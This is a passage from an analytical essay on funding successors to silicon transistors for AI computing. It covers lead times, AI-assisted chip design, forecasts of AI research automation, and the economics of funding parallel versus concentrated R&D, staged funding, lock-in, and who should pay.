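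Private investors are also much more interested than they were during the NRI's early years. Khan counts 36 semiconductor companies that received venture capital from 2007 through 2011, fewer than the 44 in 2003 alone. OLIX announced a nine-figure funding round in August 2026, and Fractile received public investment in November. Unconventional AI, Naveen Rao's startup, raised $475 million in its first round in December 2025, nearly 30 times what NIST gave the NRI in six years. These companies are designing new kinds of AI chip, but universities and public laboratories still do most of the work on the new transistors that Morgan's specialists discussed.

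Public funding in the United States has been less steady. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $11 billion for chip research and created the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a partnership between government and industry. In early 2025, rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center* criticized the center for being slow and letting established companies steer it, and reported that NIST had just dismissed two-thirds of the staff who oversaw the research programs. In August 2025 the Department of Commerce took back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the nonprofit that ran the center. The department has since made agreements with individual companies, including the $75 million letter of intent with Extropic. DARPA still funds university research jointly with the chip industry through JUMP 2.0, a program that began in 2023 and covers memory, packaging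 and whole systems as well as new devices.

These changes are a serious problem for research that takes ten years. Imec, a Belgian chip research center that rebuilding.tech recommends as a model, got more than half its money from the Flemish government throughout its first decade.

In 2025, a team in China made a 32-bit processor from two-dimensional materials. It has about 5,900 transistors, roughly as many as silicon microprocessors had in the mid-1970s. Catching up with silicon wouldn't take another fifty years, because chipmakers already know how to make very small patterns, but they still have to learn to grow the material with very few defects. American export controls restrict China's access to the equipment for making the most advanced silicon chips, so a new device that could be made with older equipment would be especially valuable there.

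### What could shorten the wait

A design that existing factories can produce avoids one of the longest delays. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that upgrading a chip factory takes about two years and building a new leading-edge one takes four to five. Extropic makes its chips from ordinary transistors, and IBM and Micron's analog chip uses a kind of flash memory already in mass production, so neither design needs a new manufacturing process before it can be sold.

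Even after a successor goes on sale, it could take years to supply a large share of new computing, because the market is growing so fast. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If that growth continued and a successor launched with 1 percent of the market, its producers would have to increase their output about 5.5-fold every year to supply half of all new computing five years later. A successor that launched in 2030 might therefore make little difference to total computing until the mid-2030s.

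Starting with a narrow use can also save time. A company can begin selling before its hardware is good at everything, then use the income and manufacturing experience to improve it. Video game sales paid for GPU development long before GPUs were used for neural networks. Sales for robots and sensors could fund spiking chips in the same way, and Lumai is starting with inference. But if the first market stays small, the company can't pay for the next generation of hardware, and silicon catches up.

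AI systems could speed up the design work. Engineers describe most digital circuits in a programming language and test them in simulation before making anything, so skill at software carries over to some extent. AI models have improved very quickly at such work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

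AI has already contributed to at least one commercial chip design. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and Google's engineers adopted the change.

Growing crystals, running wafers through a factory and testing whether devices last for years are much harder to speed up than design and simulation. Suppose design and simulation take four years of a ten-year project and AI makes them ten times faster. The project then takes 6.4 years. If silicon improves by 40 percent a year, a successor would have to be about 9 times better than silicon was at the start of the project to match it at launch, down from 29 times.

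But silicon's designers can use the same AI systems, and AlphaEvolve's change improved an ordinary digital chip. If AI raised silicon's improvement from 40 to 60 percent a year, the lead needed after 6.4 years would be 20-fold, and most of the benefit would be gone. AI would help successors more than silicon only if it were especially good at the problems that hold successors back, such as finding materials with fewer defects or adapting software to unusual machines. I don't know of good evidence on this either way.

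### If growth in computing slows first

A successor would be most useful when companies can no longer expand their computing quickly by buying more GPUs. In an article on lead times, Epoch AI predicts such a slowdown because larger projects take longer. A company can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately, but a new data center takes one to two years, and investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. With the longer lead times, it would arrive around 2035, implying average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

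A more optimistic Epoch AI report, *AI 2030*, argues that growth in computing, investment and energy will probably continue until 2030. It names a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons that growth might not continue.

What a slowdown would do to AI progress depends largely on where better algorithms come from. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they come from experiments, and that only computing power limits the number of experiments. Their model has two parts:

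- A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms.
- The algorithms improve as companies do more experiments, though new ideas may get harder to find.

If computing for training and for experiments grows at the same rate g, the time horizon grows at the rate

γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here γ is how strongly the time horizon responds to better training, λ is how much extra experiments speed up algorithmic progress, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If all three are constant, halving the growth of computing halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted, though the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models.

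They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, models reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model has to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, the milestone is delayed by seven years.

The first of those dates is already out of date. The forecast started from a doubling time of seven months, about twice METR's latest figure. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. Models would reach month-long tasks in the fall of 2027 at the current pace, and in 2028 even at the old pace, around the time OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The relationship between computing and progress could still hold, in which case a later slowdown would delay longer tasks.

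But the speedup also casts some doubt on the assumption that only computing matters. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company with faster researchers also has a reason to buy more computing for their experiments. Accounting for that purchase reduces AI's share to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

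(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, a company with a fixed stock of chips would need 3.5 times as much research labor to double its rate of progress. That would be very hard with human researchers but may be feasible with AI. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that limited computing power probably would not stop AI systems from rapidly improving their own algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues leave such self-improvement out of their model.

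Forecasts of when AI could take over AI research differ by several years. METR's February forecast, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), criticizes a more complex model in which changing one uncertain setting moves the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. That prediction assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, though Kaplan and other leaders of AI companies are now discussing how to slow it.

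If AI does take over research in 2027, a new transistor whose development starts today will still be in the laboratory. Better hardware would probably become more valuable, because automated researchers would have more ideas than chips to test them on. They could also help develop that hardware. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that hardware research has longer lead times than software research, but that automating it could make a substantial difference within a year. If progress is slower and depends mainly on computing, the need for a successor could become urgent around 2030. New chips that existing factories can make might be ready by then, but a new transistor that takes ten years to develop would go on sale in 2036.

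## Whether to fund many technologies or one

If a new device takes ten years to develop, funders have to choose candidates long before anyone knows which will work. They can spread the money over several or put it all into the most promising one. Economists have studied this choice since the 1950s, when the US Air Force had to decide how many rival aircraft and missile designs to develop.

### When a second project saves money

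In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended running several projects through the early, cheap stages of development and then dropping the weaker ones. Nelson was an economist at RAND, a research organization that studied development policy for the Air Force. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) goes through the example from Nelson's 1961 article on the same subject.

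The Air Force wants a new fighter. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40 percent chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if it has one and a poor one if it doesn't.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time |
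|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The second prototype costs $10 million but raises the chance of finding a good design from 40 to 64 percent, which saves $12 million on average in the next stage. Building two prototypes is therefore cheaper and faster than building one. The third adds $2.8 million to the expected cost and saves a little over four months, so it is worth building if each month of delay costs more than about $650,000. Nelson assumed a month of delay costs $1 million and concluded that building three prototypes was best.

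Scherer added the last row, which Nelson had left out. Trying designs one after another is the cheapest approach, because the Air Force can stop as soon as it finds a good one, but it is also the slowest.

RAND's summary of the 1959 study gives three conditions that favor funding several projects: the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Successors to silicon seem to meet all three. The specialists Morgan interviewed put an early demonstration at about a tenth of the cost of proving commercial viability, and a leading-edge factory costs $15–20 billion, according to *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025).

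The atomic bomb project shows how unreliable early rankings can be. In 1942 the American government was backing five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. Centrifuges had been one of the two favorites in December 1941, but engineers couldn't get them to work, and the government canceled the centrifuge plant less than a year later. The other favorite, gaseous diffusion, helped make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Decades of further work made centrifuges practical, so a candidate that is dropped may still work later. The bomb project is a famous success, though, and Scherer notes that nobody has systematic evidence on how widely organizations use parallel projects.

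Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, studied real projects and a computer simulation. They describe three benefits of running projects in parallel: it gives managers better information for the final choice, keeps their options open, and protects them if one approach turns out badly. They also found that managers could collect the cost data needed to choose between parallel and sequential work, and that ignoring such data was expensive.

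### Only the best result counts

Investors also spread their money, but they do so to reduce risk. The value of a financial portfolio is the sum of its parts, so holding many shares doesn't raise the average return. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) assumes instead that society benefits only from the best of several rival inventions, so if two companies solve the same problem, the worse solution adds nothing.

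This makes risky projects more attractive. Suppose a safe project is certain to make AI chips 10 times more efficient, while a risky one has a one-in-five chance of making them 50 times more efficient and otherwise produces nothing. Each gives a tenfold gain on average. Five safe projects still produce only a tenfold gain, but five risky ones have a 67 percent chance of producing a 50-fold gain, or about 34-fold on average. With financial assets, by contrast, a cautious investor would choose five safe ones over five risky ones with the same average return.

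The assumption that only the best result counts is too strict if Aifer and colleagues are right that future computers will combine many specialized chips. A second success would then also have value, and Scherer finds that this strengthens the case for parallel projects.

Payoffs also vary enormously among technologies that work. In the samples Scherer reviews, the top tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 percent of the profits. Scherer simulated this as a game of darts on boards of 100 cells, with an average payoff of about $7,000 per cell. The largest payoff on each board averaged about $335,000. When each throw cost nearly as much as it won on average, the best number of throws was between 15 and 40, but the results were erratic because they depended heavily on hitting one or two cells.

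### How many projects to fund

Suppose every project has the same chance of success, p, and the projects succeed or fail independently. The chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the first success is worth V and further ones add nothing, the nth project makes a difference only when it succeeds and all the others fail. It is worth funding if

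V × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

is more than it costs. The table uses a prize of $1 trillion, a 10 percent chance of success and a cost of $10 billion per project.

| Project | Chance that all earlier ones fail | Expected value it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100% | $100 billion |
| 5th | 66% | $66 billion |
| 10th | 39% | $39 billion |
| 22nd | 11% | $10.9 billion |
| 23rd | 10% | $9.8 billion |

On these numbers, 22 projects are worth funding. Together they cost $220 billion and have a 90 percent chance of producing at least one success. But if the prize is $100 billion, the first project only breaks even. People who disagree about whether to fund one technology or twenty may therefore be disagreeing about the size of the prize.

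A lower chance of success can justify funding more projects, because more attempts are needed to find one that works. With a prize of $1 trillion, 10 projects are worth funding if each has a 30 percent chance of success, and 35 if each has a 2 percent chance. At 1 percent, the first project only breaks even, and below that none is worth funding.

The projects don't all have to start now. Suppose a funder starts 11, waits ten years, and starts another 11 only if the first group has failed. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the expected gain after costs is about $687 billion, compared with $682 billion for starting all 22 at once. Scherer similarly calculated that choosing the right total number of projects mattered much more than the exact schedule, and that splitting the work into two rounds gave most of the benefit of going step by step. The case for starting everything immediately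 is therefore weaker than the case for trying several technologies, unless a competitor or a power shortage would make a ten-year delay unusually harmful.

### When projects fail together

The formula assumes that each project succeeds or fails independently, but successors to silicon could fail together for several reasons. Ordinary chips might improve faster than expected, software developers might refuse to leave GPUs, or demand for AI might fall.

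Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that customers won't adopt any successor, whatever its merits. If they will, each project succeeds with a chance of 20 percent. Each project's overall chance is still 10 percent, but five of them now have a

0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) = 34 percent

chance of at least one success, compared with 41 percent for independent projects. No number of projects can raise it above 50 percent. With the same $1 trillion prize and $10 billion cost, only 11 projects are worth funding instead of 22.

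A funder can also reduce the shared risk. Better programming tools, or a laboratory that tests new hardware in complete systems as ARIA's does, could make customers more willing to adopt a successor. If that raised the chance of adoption from 50 to 60 percent, the chance of success with five projects would rise by nearly 7 percentage points. Adding a sixth project instead would raise it by only about 3 points. Once a funder is backing enough projects, money for shared tools does more good than money for another device.

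Funders should also choose candidates that would fail for different reasons. Two optical processors probably share the problem of converting signals between light and electricity, and carbon nanotubes and two-dimensional materials both need factories to make billions of transistors with almost no defects. Funding one optical processor and one of these materials is therefore a better hedge than funding two of either kind. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that if a problem has only one correct solution, the failure of one approach makes the others more likely to work. If two such approaches each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 20 percent, compared with 19 percent if they are independent and 10 percent if they always succeed or fail together.

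### What a successor might be worth

The $1 trillion prize comes from Thompson and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing. Their model has five stages:

1. Estimate how much of the growth in each part of the American economy comes from better chips.
2. Estimate from data on desktop, mobile and server chips how much buyers value speed, energy efficiency and transistor density.
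3. Connect the two, to find how improvements in chips have turned into economic growth.
4. Use the chip industry's 2022 roadmap to predict how much each successor could improve chips, and calculate what that would be worth.
5. Find the combinations of technologies with the greatest expected benefit.

Thompson and colleagues find that one year of progress in chips raises American productivity by $20–40 billion, and by another $8–16 billion as other industries use it. Because the gain is permanent, they value it at $600 billion to $1 trillion in today's money, which implies an interest rate of roughly 5 percent. At 7 percent, the gain would be worth $400–800 billion.

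They value a 100-fold improvement in speed at over $1 trillion, in energy efficiency at about $400 billion, and in density at about $100 billion. All three together would be worth around $10 trillion, far more than the sum of their separate values, because each makes the others more useful. Under the formula above, a $400 billion prize would justify 14 projects at $10 billion each.

In the last stage, they ran 3 million simulations for each portfolio size (one, three or five technologies), varying the chances of success and how much the technologies reinforced each other. They counted how often each technology appeared in the best portfolio.

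They advise funding early research broadly, at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for each promising technology, and continuing into the expensive later stages wherever a large improvement is reasonably likely. They consider a $10 billion investment attractive even with a 10 percent chance of success or less. At 10 percent, the expected return exceeds the investment if success is worth more than $100 billion. They also estimate that getting a successor even a few years late would cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

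### How far to trust the estimate

The chances of success are assumptions, and 10 percent per technology could easily be too high, since the industry's own search for a new switch found none. At 1 percent, a $10 billion project needs a $1 trillion prize to break even. Cheap early research is much less sensitive to the chance of success, since a $100 million project with the same prize breaks even at one chance in 10,000.

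The roadmap data covers 14 categories of successor but has numerical estimates for only 8, according to NNCTA's *Integrated Summary*, an overview from the American research network that commissioned both the MIT model and Morgan's interviews. A model that relies on these estimates is little help in assessing the other six. Thompson and colleagues' published error bars also cover only economic uncertainty, not uncertainty about the devices, which can be large. The tunnel transistor's simulated advantages, for example, mostly disappeared in real materials.

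The most important problem is which silicon chips to compare the successor with. Thompson and colleagues measure gains against a silicon baseline and start from the view that Moore's law is ending. But the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductor RD Programs Essential Innovation for U.S. Technology Leadership* (2025) describes Moore's law as continuing. If silicon keeps improving while a successor is in development, the benefit is only the successor's gain over the silicon chips on sale when it launches.

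The effect could be very large. Assume that every doubling of energy efficiency has the same value, so that a 100-fold gain is worth $400 billion and a tenfold gain half as much. A device that is 100 times better than today's silicon has the following value if it takes ten years to arrive:

| Silicon's yearly improvement | Lead at launch | Value of the lead | $10 billion projects worth funding |
|---|---|---|---|
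| None | 100× | $400 billion | 14 |
| 10% | 39× | $320 billion | 11 |
| 40% | 3.5× | $110 billion | 1 |

The number of projects worth funding falls from 14 to 1 even though the successor technologies are the same. The assumption that each doubling is worth the same is only a rough guess, but a 3.5-fold lead would also be worth much less than a 100-fold one under any reasonable alternative.

The estimate may be too low for AI for other reasons. Thompson and colleagues used data from before the recent growth in AI spending, and a chip that eased a power shortage could be worth much more than the money it saves on electricity. On the other hand, they value only processors and leave out memory, which accounts for most of the component cost of an AI chip. Their estimate also covers the benefit to the United States of having a successor rather than none. If another country would develop the same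 device a few years later, the United States gains only those years from its funding, plus any advantage of being first.

Even so, a large error in the estimate barely affects the case for early research. If the true prize is $50 billion instead of $1 trillion, a $100 million demonstration is still worth funding even if its chance of success is well below 1 percent, as long as private investors will pay for the later stages of anything that works.

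### The case for concentrating on one

The formula treats a project as something with a fixed price, but funders also choose how much to give each one. Suppose a government has $10 billion. A single project with all the money has a 30 percent chance of success, and a project with $2 billion has a smaller chance, q. Five small projects beat the large one if

1 − (1 − q)⁵ > 0.3

which requires q to be above 6.9 percent. If q is 8 percent, the five have a 34 percent chance between them and the government should split the money. If q is 5 percent, they have only 23 percent and it should concentrate. A fifth of the money has to buy a little more than a fifth of the chance.

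In chipmaking, a fraction of the funding often buys a much smaller fraction of the progress. A factory that is one-fifth complete produces nothing, and a device needs design tools, compilers and trained engineers before anyone can use it. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that a single project is better when such returns to scale outweigh the benefits of variety.

The machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on today's chips show how expensive the last stages of development can be. In the late 1980s, many people in the industry thought the technology was infeasible. American public money paid for some of the early research, and a group of companies then spent $10–17 billion to make it commercially viable, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *American Semiconductor Research*. Only one company, ASML, can now make the machines. Splitting that money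 among five rival methods might have left all five unfinished.

Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, model a user who becomes more productive with a technology by using it. Users who switch to a better technology temporarily lose some of that expertise, and they lose more when the leap is bigger, so they may never switch. Programmers would keep most of their expertise with a new transistor that runs existing programs, but would lose most of it with a machine that computes by random sampling. Spreading engineers over five such machines would slow the learning on each.

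Experience can also decide which technology wins. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) considers two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them. Suppose half of all buyers would get a value of 10 from technology A and 8 from B, while the other half would get the reverse. Each sale raises that technology's value to later buyers by 0.1. At first, buyers choose the technology that suits them. But once A leads by more than 20 customers, even buyers who would have preferred B choose A, so B never gets another customer. Buyers arrive in random order, so luck can determine the winner, even if B would have been better after the same amount of use. Arthur's examples of competing technologies included silicon and gallium arsenide, another material for fast chips.

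Economists call this lock-in. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), a later version of the argument, adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily undo it. In the example, if A is 1,000 customers ahead, no buyer who prefers B will choose it without a subsidy worth about 98.

Nuclear power may be a real case of an early lead helping an inferior technology dominate. Most reactors use ordinary water for cooling, a design that Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, considers inferior to some alternatives. Cowan traces its dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early for submarines and developed it intensively. By the time a civilian market appeared, the design had a long lead. GPUs gained their lead in a similar way, through earlier development for video games.

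Lock-in is a reason both to concentrate funding and to spread it. Small grants to many projects won't overcome silicon's enormous head start, but choosing a successor too early is dangerous because the choice is so hard to reverse. *Tortoises and Hares* (Cowan, 1991) models a central authority that controls which technology each buyer adopts. Central control can raise the expected value of the whole process, but one technology still ends up dominating, and it isn't always the best. This suggests exploring several technologies while they are cheap and giving most of the later money to one or two.

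The formulas leave out limits on people and their attention. In a comment published with Klein's *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962), Scherer warned that many parallel projects can use up the best engineers. Managers can also fall behind when engineers produce alternatives faster than anyone can evaluate them, and Scherer had seen projects break down for this reason.

Public budgets are often too small for the later stages of development. NNCTA estimates that without private money, even the 2022 CHIPS Act could bring at most one or two new devices to commercial readiness, unless work on one device also helped the others. The Semiconductor Industry Association advises the government against either spreading research money evenly or putting it all into one technology or place. It warns that equipping several universities to process the large wafers used in modern factories could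 exhaust the new national chip center's budget and add few new capabilities.

### Paying in stages

Staged funding combines the two approaches by starting many projects and finishing few. Suppose a funder has ten candidates, each with a 10 percent chance of eventually working. An early demonstration costs $100 million and full development costs $10 billion. Each candidate has a 30 percent chance of passing the demonstration, and all those that would eventually work pass, so a candidate that passes has a one-in-three chance of working.

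- Without a test, developing all ten costs $100 billion and has a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success.
- With a test, ten demonstrations cost $1 billion. On average three candidates pass, and developing them costs $30 billion. The chance of success is still 65 percent, but the expected total is $31 billion.

A test can also make a project worth starting when it otherwise wouldn't be. If the prize is $80 billion, a $10 billion project with a 10 percent chance of success has an expected loss of $2 billion. Now suppose the funder first pays $100 million for a test and continues only if the candidate passes, which happens 30 percent of the time. A candidate that passes has a one-third chance of success, so continuing is worth 80/3 − 10 = $16.7 billion on average. The expected gain from starting the project, including the cost of the test, is 0.3 × 16.7 − 0.1 = $4.9 billion.

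Roberts and Weitzman (1979), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, show that this holds more generally. For example, an oil well may look unprofitable on average, but a seismic survey can still be worth funding because it is cheap and the company drills only if the results are good. The more uncertain the benefits, the more the option to stop is worth, so a funder should be willing to start projects with worse average prospects.

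All of this depends on early tests being informative. Klein, another RAND economist, studied about fifty cases of military development and thought they usually were. A test of a jet engine's new parts cost perhaps $5–15 million and greatly improved predictions of the engine's performance, although serious problems could still appear after $150 million had been spent. In seven of eight missile programs, forecasts of the completion date improved fairly steadily as work went on.

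But in ten of the twelve radar programs Klein's group examined, engineers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it. Scherer's comment may explain this: developers learn early whether a device can work at all, but only later whether it will be reliable, cheap to run and useful. Klein disagreed with Scherer about how far good planning could prevent such surprises.

The questions that decide whether a new chip technology succeeds can often be answered only late in its development. A processor with thousands of nanotube transistors shows that the transistors can work together, but not how many of 300 billion would be defective or whether customers would adapt their software.

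A test that wrongly rejects good candidates can cost more than it saves when the prize is large. If the demonstration rejects a fifth of the candidates that would have worked, the chance of at least one success falls from 65 to 57 percent. With a prize of $1 trillion, that drop costs about $86 billion, more than the roughly $70 billion saved by not developing all ten. With a prize of $400 billion, the drop costs only about $34 billion, and the funder should still rely on the test. A funder who believes in a trillion-dollar prize should therefore be slow to give up on candidates, and should return to some of the rejected ones if the others fail.

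Even so, keeping a variety of candidates at the start costs little compared with the later stages. Twelve demonstrations at $100 million each come to $1.2 billion. Taking four of them to commercial viability adds $4 billion, and one factory adds $15–20 billion. The demonstrations are about 5 percent of the total. The case for funding several successors is strongest at the demonstration stage, while the case for concentration is strongest at the factory stage.

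### Who should pay

Companies pay for most chip research. In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association put private spending in the United States at about $50 billion a year and public spending at about $6 billion, or 11 percent of the total. Most of the private money goes to improving products that companies already sell or soon will.

An investor also gets only part of the benefit from a new technology, because customers and imitators get the rest. In the earlier example, society should fund 22 projects for a prize of $1 trillion. A single investor who controlled all the projects and could keep a fifth of the prize, or $200 billion, would fund only 7. One who could keep a tenth would only break even on the first project.

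Competition narrows the gap. Each of several rivals hopes to win the whole $200 billion, and doesn't mind that its success might merely take the prize from someone else. With n rivals, each can expect an equal share of

$200 billion × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / n

which stays above the $10 billion cost for up to 16 rivals. Scherer makes the same point in general terms. Society usually wants more parallel projects than private companies would choose, though a race to be first may bring the numbers closer.

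But Dasgupta and Maskin show that such races push companies toward projects that are too similar. If two companies both succeed, the second success adds nothing for society, yet each company had a chance of winning the prize. So companies have too little reason to avoid projects that are likely to succeed in the same circumstances as a rival's. Counting projects alone can therefore make private funding look more diverse than it is.

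A government should judge its spending by what that spending adds to private investment. In the earlier example, if investors are already funding seven independent projects, publicly funding an eighth adds about $48 billion of expected value. Funding one of the first seven adds nothing if investors would have paid for it anyway. At least some startups with unusual chip designs, such as Unconventional AI, can already raise private money. The case for public funding is stronger for new transistor materials, which take longer to develop and depend mostly on universities and public laboratories.

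Groups disagree about how close to the market public research should be. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, wants industry to have a strong voice in the national chip center and the center to concentrate on technologies 5 to 15 years from production. IFP, an American think tank, wants the center to work independently on long-term problems that no company has a reason to tackle. Similarly, rebuilding.tech credits public money with keeping established companies from taking control of successful chip partnerships during their first decade. Companies know more about what a factory can produce, but those with large investments in silicon have less reason to want it replaced.

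Governments can also help without choosing a technology. NNCTA recommends requiring companies that receive subsidies for new American factories to give researchers some access to those factories. Several research groups can put their designs on one wafer and share the cost, so each can test a device on commercial equipment without a factory of its own. University prototyping laboratories are cheaper and can try more materials, but they are unlikely to support the full production process that a commercial device needs. Shared access would lower the cost of every candidate that existing factories can handle, including those that private investors already fund.
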